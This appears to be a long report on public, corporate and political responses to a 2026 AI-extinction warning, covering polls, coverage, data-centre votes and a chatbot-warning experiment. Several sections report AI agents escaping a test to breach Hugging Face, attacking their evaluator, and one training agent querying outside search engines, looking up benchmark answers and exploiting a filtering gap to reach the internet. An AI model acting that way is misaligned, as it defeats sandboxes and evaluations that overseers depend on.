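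Some people who heard the warning did not accept it. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, and others treated her as "the weird friend". At an event in the San Francisco Bay Area that Thursday, an executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives and found none who took the threat to humanity seriously.

### Competing explanations of the warning

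Axios gave the main reason for listening to insiders, which is that the large companies work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early results from later ones. Their staff may therefore be warning about progress that nobody outside can observe. Zeteo found it remarkable that so many current employees of AI companies, some with "safety" in their job descriptions, replied to Coxon in agreement.

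The science writer Philip Ball complains in *Prospect* that reporters hardly questioned where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. His example is the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and she could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that the industry has exploited a century of stories about rebellious machines to present its founders as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that industry figures are believed whether they are enthusiastic or afraid, while outside critics are ignored or labelled sceptics. In an earlier piece, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people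 less reliable commentators.

Ball's complaint is a fair criticism of *Newsnight* but not of all the coverage. The Wall Street Journal described the belief that AI will cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts, and the BBC itself sought out sceptics. Marcus (2026) assesses insiders' expertise more precisely in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues thought but that other parts of the thread were speculative or outside his expertise. That seems right, because three years of pretraining work qualify someone to describe the mood in the office and how fast models are improving, but much less to judge whether a future system would kill everyone.

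Allies of the Trump administration and of the technology industry suspected an organised campaign. They suggested that non-profits concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon on his exit and amplified it to win regulation. They pointed to past ties between such groups and staff at AI companies. Trump's talk of a conspiracy fitted this view. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. Marcus says that a widely shared thread portraying Coxon as a Democratic operative contained no real evidence.

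Coxon had evidently prepared some publicity, since the Wall Street Journal carried his warning on the day he posted it, but that does little to explain 142 million views. Campaigners had wanted such an audience for years and would presumably have reached one sooner if they had known how.

Some people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind found the warning funny. The BBC collected their reactions, which included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, gives their reasons. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. But Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research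 company, said people laughed partly because employees of AI companies had long known of the idea that AI might kill everyone.

Jain's explanation is almost the opposite of Fraser's, because people can laugh at old news without thinking it false. Coxon partly conceded the complaint about detail, writing that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey and that he needed to work on it, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. The BBC's sceptics and the employees who agreed with Coxon on X chose to speak up or were chosen by reporters, so neither group shows what most AI researchers think. Testing Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" would require a survey of them.

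Hubinger's reply also attracted suspicion, because he still worked for a company that was weeks from selling shares. Axios reports that many people saw it as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The London firm Public First polled Americans on this suspicion for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish news report, says that about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology might destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

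Many people discounted the warnings because of their source, but they were a minority. In a Quinnipiac University Poll later that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, many people think these executives are sincere about the danger but still do not trust them.

### Why this warning and not an earlier one

Other insiders had left AI companies with public warnings, and Lichtenberg compares how many people saw them.

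| Resignation | Main message | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike from OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon from Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 100 million within days |

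Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes is about a company's priorities, and readers could take it for an office dispute. Sharma's message was even vaguer. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), he wrote in a poetic tone about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Coxon made the claim in words that readers could understand without background knowledge, and a senior colleague who had not resigned confirmed it and gave a number. But Soares and Yudkowsky had put "everyone dies" in the title of their book a year earlier, so plain wording can't be the whole explanation.

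The speaker's standing explains even less. Hinton was far more eminent when he left Google in 2023. Axios described Coxon as a low-level employee, which Marcus disputes because Coxon had spent two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares was a reason to think him sincere, but it can hardly have set off the post's initial spread, because Axios reported it on 9 September, when the post already had over 115 million views.

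### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face that Engagious had described to its focus groups happened in July 2026. According to The Straits Times, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken in. Coxon said the agents had acted entirely of their own accord. In The Washington Times (2026) he counts the breach among the "warning shots" that had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Hugging Face joked about the breach in a document briefly on its website, which told AI agents to get their high scores elsewhere because there was no need to hack the company.

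Unlike Hinton, Coxon could point to a recent event, the breach, in which AI systems had slipped out of their makers' control. This made one step in the argument much easier to picture. Rakesh Shah, a vice-president at the software company Quest, said that customers who used to assume nobody would attack them were now preparing to be hacked.

It is less clear that the breach made the public receptive in advance. Most people in Engagious's focus groups had still not heard of it in August. The employees' letter came out soon after the breach and had over a thousand signatures, but it drew a much smaller audience than Coxon did. The breach probably mattered more to journalists and legislators, who already knew about it, and to members of the public who learned of it from coverage of his resignation.

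### Data centres, and luck

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is anger over data centres. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Three organisations that track opinion found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, Gallup and YouGov both put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or more. During the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already disliked AI companies over electricity bills may have been readier to believe that the companies were reckless in other ways.

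The timing fits, but it would also fit anything else that got worse for the industry between 2023 and 2026. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate forms of hostility towards the same thing. The two could still reinforce each other if people who came to distrust the companies over one became more open to criticism about the other. A survey could test this by checking whether people who opposed data centres in the spring became more worried about extinction in the autumn than people who did not.

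The response to an earlier documentary suggests that a warning needed more than a receptive public to have an impact. In March, when opinion on data centres had already begun to turn, the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. It received mixed reviews and had less impact than he had expected. In the week Coxon resigned, friends and family started calling Roher to ask how worried they should be. People had to choose to see his film, whereas Coxon's thread reached them through other people's reposts and then through the news.

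Luck may have played a large part in the success of Coxon's warning. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep encountering it, which leads more of them to repeat it. A cascade can begin with something as trivial as which accounts share a post in its first hour. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong. Because chance can matter this much, there may be no satisfying explanation for why his warning succeeded. Even with the same breach and the same data centres, his thread might have ended up with six million views, as Leike's did, if different accounts had shared it in the first hour.

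### Whether beliefs changed

Testing whether the warning changed beliefs would require putting the same question to similar people just before and just after 8 September. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare, and the September polls that attracted the most attention mostly used new questions.

Politico's survey of 2,064 adults is the best known. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a similar share from a poll taken more than three years earlier, so the 63% is probably not the result of one frightening week. YouGov asked a similar question for Yahoo in October 2025. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes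 a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, three months before Coxon resigned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
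| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

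These figures don't establish a trend, because they come from different questions. Someone who has thought for years that the chance of extinction is about one in ten would deny that extinction is likely, might well call the risk moderate, and would certainly say they were concerned. That person could be counted in the 63% and the 73% but not the 27% without changing their mind.

Pollsters repeated a few questions. Reuters and Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) from April and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats its 2023 question about whether AI might end the human race.

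| Question | Earlier readings | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals only (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives only (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

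Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 people in September. If their August sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year before the resignation and then fell by two. Neither question mentions extinction, so someone could become more afraid of it without answering differently. But if the warning had transformed people's view of AI, it should have had some effect on these answers.

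YouGov's series asks directly about the end of the human race, and liberals' concern rose a great deal, but it is hard to tell when. Among all adults, concern was 46% in YouGov's April 2023 poll, taken just after the pause letter, and 43% in its November poll. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a survey with the same wording found 36% in late 2024, and the Longterm Wiki's summary of a YouGov poll puts it back at 43% by June 2025. The September reading came more than a year later, and liberals may have become more worried at any point in between. The question is also ambiguous. People can be "concerned" because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible, and a week of news coverage could raise the second kind of concern without changing anyone's estimate of the chance.

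Opinions on the pace of AI were similarly settled before Coxon resigned. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Its July poll found 63%, but 11% of respondents chose none of the three speeds, and excluding them raises the figure to 71%. The Associated Press and NORC found 64% in October. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that in 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

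In a Reuters/Ipsos poll after the resignation, 55% said that slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News found that people wanted to slow development without stopping it. Quinnipiac offered several options, and 47% chose slowing down while another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. That 48% is no higher than the lowest support for a pause in the 2023 polls, although Politico included an argument with each option and the earlier questions differed.

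The evidence therefore fits a change in salience better than a change in belief. In September, many people who had long told pollsters that AI might end humanity seem to have started talking about it. Jain's poll shows that salience had room to grow. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, only about one in 14 named AI as one of their two top issues, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

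This conclusion is provisional, because the evidence for greater salience comes from page views, book sales and reporters' anecdotes. A late-September repeat of Jain's question about top issues would have been a much better test. Averages can also stay steady while people move in opposite directions, as YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives suggest.

### How the parties changed places

In a Reuters and Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 saw AI as a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden's voters, according to Business Insider. In Politico's poll of September 2026, the figures were about 70% for Kamala Harris's voters and 60% for Trump's. The two polls asked different questions, but other research shows a similar shift. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew Research Center surveys from 2021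 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%.

Democrats have since become the more worried party on most measures. In the October survey by ABC News and its partners, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Politico's poll, the same share of Trump's and Harris's voters (17%) thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more of Harris's voters (26%) than Trump's (17%) saw a significant risk. Even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than continued development (40%).

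Republicans may be following Trump, who dismissed the warnings as a hoax five days after Coxon's post. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in May (77% against 68%) and July (68% against 56%), so his remark can't have created the gap, but it may have widened it. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times, though a different pollster asked the question.

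## What people, companies and governments did after the September 2026 warnings

Coxon's thread of 8 September gave the public almost nothing to do, but over the next twelve weeks some Britons said they had cut back on AI, American voters rejected data centres, rival chief executives endorsed a slowdown, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days. The warnings did not necessarily cause any of this. To judge whether they did, it helps to check whether each change was already under way when Coxon posted, what reasons people gave for acting, and whether other evidence supports those reasons.

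### People who said they used AI less

In late September the polling firm Opinium surveyed British adults for the radio station LBC. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 said the same. The vast majority of those who reported a change had cut down rather than stopped. Priya Minhas of Opinium concluded that the warnings were affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

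The poll is the most direct evidence that extinction warnings changed what ordinary people do. But it relies on people to report both a change in their behaviour and its cause, and they are often wrong about the cause. LBC also describes the cause in two ways, as warnings about a threat to humanity and as "recent coverage", which could include stories about hacking or lost jobs.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June, before the warnings, in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working as they already did (22%). Some people who had cut back for these reasons could later tell pollsters that the warnings were the cause. Suppose a woman stopped pasting work emails into ChatGPT in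 May because she worried about privacy. If a pollster asks in September whether the warnings have led her to use AI less, she may say yes because she uses it less and has heard the warnings. The poll would then count her together with somebody who deleted the app after reading about Coxon.

The figure may be higher among younger people simply because more of them use AI, and only users can cut down. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reports that 54% of adults used AI tools, compared with 79% of those aged 16 to 24 and 74% of those aged 25 to 34, according to figures published in April by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. If Opinium's figures cover all adults, a little over 40% of AI users had cut down or stopped, both among the young and overall, so the warnings may not have affected young people more than anyone else.

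Two in five users is also a very large share to have cut back after a few weeks of news. The figure is more believable if "using it less" includes small changes, such as asking one fewer question a week. Some people may also have exaggerated, since cutting down sounded prudent that month.

### Why usage figures don't settle the matter

Visits to ChatGPT reached a record in September 2026, and visits to Claude also rose, although staff at Claude's maker, Anthropic, had just said that AI might kill everyone. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, a 2026 Russian report on research by the marketing agency Graphite, puts ChatGPT's visits that month at 61.35 billion, up almost 20% after seven flat months. Claude's website had 950 million visits in August, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*, and about 1,004 million in September, according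 to El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?*. Both Claude figures are estimates by the traffic-tracking company Similarweb.

The Britons in Opinium's poll may have been right about themselves, because even a large change in their behaviour would barely affect ChatGPT's worldwide use. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so almost one in four is about 13 million people. Even if all of them had used ChatGPT every week, they would have made up only about 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users. If they had used it as much as the average user and then all halved their use, worldwide use would have fallen by about 0.5%, which growth elsewhere could easily hide. Even the United States, where Coxon's warning got most of its coverage, accounts for only 8.8% of traffic to the main AI assistants.

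Rising use within Britain would not refute the poll either, because new users can add more use than existing users cut. For example, 54 out of 100 adults might each use a chatbot ten times a week, or 540 times in total. Some months later, 66 might use one, with 24 of them having cut down to eight times a week and the rest at ten. Total weekly use would have risen 13%, to 612, even though more than a third of users had cut back.

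Something like what Opinium reported may have happened. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, puts the share of adults who use chatbots at two thirds. That is higher than the 54% reported in April, though the earlier figure was for AI tools generally. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in late October that half of Britons still used AI every week. These figures make it very unlikely that people stopped using AI in large numbers, but Opinium hadn't reported that. They could miss a drop in how often people use AI, because someone who now opens ChatGPT on two days a week instead of five is still a weekly user.

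Figures for visits also depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Graphite's total for ChatGPT includes mobile apps, while El Destape reports only browser visits, which came to 5.9 billion in the same month, less than a tenth of Graphite's total. ChatGPT's market share is 81% by Graphite's count for July to September and 56% by the browser count for September. Neither count shows how many people made the visits.

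The fall in Claude's downloads is weak evidence that the warnings discouraged people from using AI. Monthly downloads in the United States fell from a peak of 7.42 million in March to 3.26 million in September, according to Big Technology, but the peak came six months before the warnings and followed a surge from about 670,000 in January. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* reports that Claude's average daily sessions weakened in July and August and that more American subscribers were cancelling, all before Coxon resigned.

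Surveys from before September show different trends in AI use, so there is no agreed baseline for judging the effect of the warnings. *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, July 2026) reported a survey in which heavy daily use had fallen by 31% in a year, with privacy and over-dependence among people's concerns. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) found that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week had risen from 8% in March to 19% in August. An analyst who started from the first trend would expect use to fall in September with or without the warnings, while one who started from the second would expect a rise and might count even flat use as an effect of the warnings.

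The research group Epoch AI, which ran the second of those surveys with Ipsos, again questioned 2,015 Americans on 9–11 October. But the highest answer was now "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), so the results can't show whether use on six days or more had changed. The best test of Opinium's result would be to follow the same British accounts from August to October and compare each person's use with its earlier trend. The companies presumably have the records to do this.

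### Donations, books and careers

Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a safety group that depends mainly on grants. He noticed several individual donations in the two days after Coxon's post, including one for $40,000, according to the Hindustan Times. The warnings are by far the most likely cause, because such gifts were unusual for Palisade and arrived so quickly. The donations show that a few people acted, but they are weak evidence about the wider public, because someone who can give $40,000 to an AI safety group is not a typical member of the public and may have known about Palisade for years.

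The jump in sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is another measured change whose timing fits the warnings. Buying a book costs money, but it is closer to attention than to action, since a buyer may only want to find out whether the warning is true.

The chief executive of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said that about half his customers had expressed anxiety about AI on calls that week. At a team dinner that Thursday, staff decided to review all the company's risk-management systems. They were concerned that an error in a customer's system could lead to an injection of the wrong drug, a more immediate risk than extinction.

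Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Joe Benton, one of the Anthropic researchers who publicly backed Coxon, had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier and planned to work on independent evaluations of AI. Coxon's thread therefore can't have caused his departure, though he may seem to have followed Coxon out of the company. Both men were probably responding to things they had seen at work.

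Joining a campaign group or marching would be stronger evidence of commitment than buying a book, because it takes up people's time. To credit the warnings with bringing in members, a group would need to compare September's new members with those of earlier months and see how many were still active by Christmas. Later marches can at least be compared with the one in London in February, which drew about 300 people.

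### The votes against data centres

On 3 November, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and opponents of data centres won nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. Unlike the Opinium poll, these results record what people did, and they affected what companies could build.

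Opponents' reasons mostly predated Coxon's warning. Capital B reported that they cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. National opinion had turned against data centres by March. Organisers also have to draft a measure and get it onto the ballot, so many of these campaigns were probably running before September. Organisers tend to pursue measures where they expect to win, so the near-sweep is a poor guide to how the whole country would have voted.

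The warnings could still have increased turnout or widened some margins. A voter annoyed about her electricity bill might have gone to the polls because she had also come to think that AI companies were reckless. Researchers could test this by asking voters with similar bills how worried they were about extinction, and checking whether the more worried ones had voted against data centres more often. Even then, a general dislike of AI companies might explain both the worry and the votes.

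Whatever the motive, it's unclear whether these votes reduce the danger Coxon described. A town that refuses a data centre protects its own water supply, but it slows the development of dangerous models only if the company can't build elsewhere.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, only four days after Coxon's post. In it he argued that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He did not propose to stop training. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, he wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Singh sets out his three steps:

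1. The leading companies give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained.
2. AI companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another.
3. Countries coordinate worldwide, possibly with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei gave two main reasons for his new caution. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system evaluating them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a main reason.

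Amodei's position had been developing for some time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying he had become convinced "over the last few months". He had also signed the employees' letter about pacing development. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a slowdown in June, and Altman did so in late July. Altman said slowing down had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

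The warnings probably didn't give Amodei the idea, though they may well have affected when he published it. He also had a reason not to mention Coxon, since a chief executive looks better responding to evidence than giving in to a former employee. Only his drafts and messages from early September could show whether he had planned to publish that week.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving evaluators access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but said the details needed work. The commitments from Anthropic and Altman go further than the 2023 extinction statement because outsiders can check whether evaluators have been let in.

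But the first step is the only one of the three that a company can take alone, and it doesn't slow AI development by itself. Anthropic could host an evaluator in its offices and still train models at full speed. A slowdown would require rivals to cooperate, and The Business Times noted that competition authorities might not allow this and that investors might object.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

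OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top AI models mostly because of a fault in its own systems. On 20 September, an AI agent was practising web searches during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's task was to find information about a particular person from clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no connection to the live internet.

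When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then inferred that the question might come from BrowseComp, a published test of how well agents find obscure information, and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the test. At some point it also found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot.

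OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, until it had closed the gap and retested the system. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company had set AI agents to attack its own defences, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that had given models limited internet access.

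OpenAI said that its safety case, the argument that training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. This is the company's own account of its motives, but it is consistent with what the company did, which was to pause when the assumption failed and resume after repairs. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on 18 August. Coxon had not yet said anything, so the viral resignation evidently did not prompt the halt.

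The September pause covered more than the August one. Public alarm may have made OpenAI quicker to stop everything, or more willing to announce that it had, but a second escape in three months would have been reason enough on its own. OpenAI stopped alone for eleven days while it repaired its network, whereas campaigners had asked in 2023 for an industry-wide pause.

### Bills, speeches and laws

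Politicians responded to the warnings mostly with statements and proposals. The most far-reaching proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December. By then, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

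Other politicians sought more limited measures. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were compulsory safeguards and a testing regime. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that international cooperation on AI would be central to his country's G20 presidency the following year. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report, says that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced discussions with leading AI laboratories and cooperation with other countries on evaluating models and giving early warning of danger.

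The warnings probably affected the timing and tone of these statements. Politicians knew that their audiences were worried, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer said many people had sent him the original article about Coxon and asked what Congress was doing. The warnings gave him and Sanders a larger audience, but both men had taken up the subject earlier. Gottheimer had already introduced bills on AI oversight, and Sanders had been discussing the subject with Hinton since 2023.

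On 19 September, Trump announced that he intended to create an "AI force". He had dismissed the warnings as a hoax only days earlier, so he was probably thinking of the race with China, not conceding to the people giving the warnings.

A speech or a bill is like an individual's intention. It shows what a politician wants to happen, but many things can stop it, including a hostile president, a divided Congress and the next crisis. The speaker of the House had already ruled out a moratorium. Legislators often need years to pass a law on a subject this complicated, so a few months is a short time to judge by.

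### Dividing the credit

| Action | Evidence | What came before 8 September | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britons using AI less | Self-report | 42% already limited their use in June | Mixed, with privacy worries important and the warnings' share unknown |
| Gifts to Palisade and extra book sales | Reports from the recipient and the publisher | Individual gifts were unusual, and sales were lower | The warnings |
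| Votes against data centres | Official counts | Opposition was widespread by March | Older grievances |
| Access for outside evaluators | Public commitments | Company heads were already discussing a slowdown | Incidents and faster AI development |
| OpenAI's pause | The company's account | It had announced a narrower pause in August | The escape of 20 September |
| Bills and speeches | Public record | Some of the same politicians were already active | Mixed, with the warnings affecting timing |

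Only the smallest actions can be attributed to the warnings alone. The warnings may have affected the timing, scale or publicity of larger actions, but this is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened in September without Coxon.

Warnings are also difficult to separate from the incidents that led to them. Coxon and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face breach, so it could have prompted both the warning and the essay at about the same time, even if neither man had read the other. But the breach is not a complete explanation either. An engineer has to decide that a breach is serious and persuade colleagues to act on it, and people inside the companies had been making that argument for years.

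### What efficacy predicts

Many people can give up a chatbot fairly easily, but someone who deletes ChatGPT because they fear extinction doesn't make the systems they fear any less likely to escape control. They also can't avoid AI altogether. In the King's College London survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI if they wanted to.

Witte's model therefore predicts that many people who take the extinction warning seriously will manage their fear rather than reduce the danger. Using AI less could be one way to do that, if it distances them from a frightening subject. It could equally be a sensible response to another danger. For example, someone who stops telling a chatbot about her health protects her privacy, regardless of the extinction risk.

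Some may have cut down as a boycott, which would work only if many people joined and the companies lost money. Most would have no payment to cancel, at least in the United States, where only 4.5% of consumers had an active personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, according to NDTV Profit. Opinium could distinguish these motives by asking those who cut down what they expected to achieve by it. A boycotter would probably have urged friends to do the same, while somebody managing fear might also have stopped reading news about AI.

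Research on fear appeals also suggests that the reduction will fade. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had about twice as much effect on one-off actions as on repeated ones. Unlike making a single donation, using AI less requires a person to stick to her decision every time a chatbot would save her time.

The other events of that autumn broadly fit the model. Residents could vote down a particular data centre, and OpenAI could close a particular gap in its network. Anthropic could let evaluators in without anyone's permission, and it adopted that part of Amodei's plan first. Where the remedy needed an agreement between rivals or countries, the response was mainly speeches. Nobody measured how effective the people involved thought their actions would be, so these events don't test the model. Residents also had bills to pay, and OpenAI had its own security to protect,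 so both had reasons to act that were unrelated to extinction.

Most of the British public already supported collective remedies, the only kind that could reduce the danger of extinction. In LBC's poll, 69% wanted more regulation of AI, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop developing them. In total, 55% wanted a pause or a stop, more than twice the share who said they had changed their own habits.

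The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gave Americans a bill to mention in a letter, which Coxon's thread had not. But a sweeping ban with little chance of passing may leave them feeling as powerless as before. If efficacy matters as much as Witte thought, Casar's narrower ban could produce more letters even though it would offer less protection. Campaigners could test this by randomly assigning supporters to read about one bill or the other and counting how many in each group write to Congress.

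## Warnings shown to people while they use a chatbot

Warnings shown in a chatbot, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", concern small, concrete risks like a wrong diagnosis or a one-sided argument. Readers can respond straight away by checking the answer, whereas people who hear an extinction warning have to look for something useful to do. Researchers can also assign chatbot warnings at random and record what people do next. The evidence that Britons used AI less after September 2026 came from asking them.

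### Warning cards about health questions

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment on health questions, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one. The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot's screen. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad health conversation and explained what was wrong with it.

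Two of the four versions of the cards covered the risks of language models in general, and the other two covered the risks of using them for health. One version of each kind also explained why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and often can't trace a claim to its source. Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, on subjects such as high blood sugar, loneliness and arthritis.

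People who saw the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for people who saw only the usual line (*d* = −0.45). If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the comparison group trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards did. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference.

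The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cards described a threat but gave people little sense of how to respond to it effectively. In written comments, many people said they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

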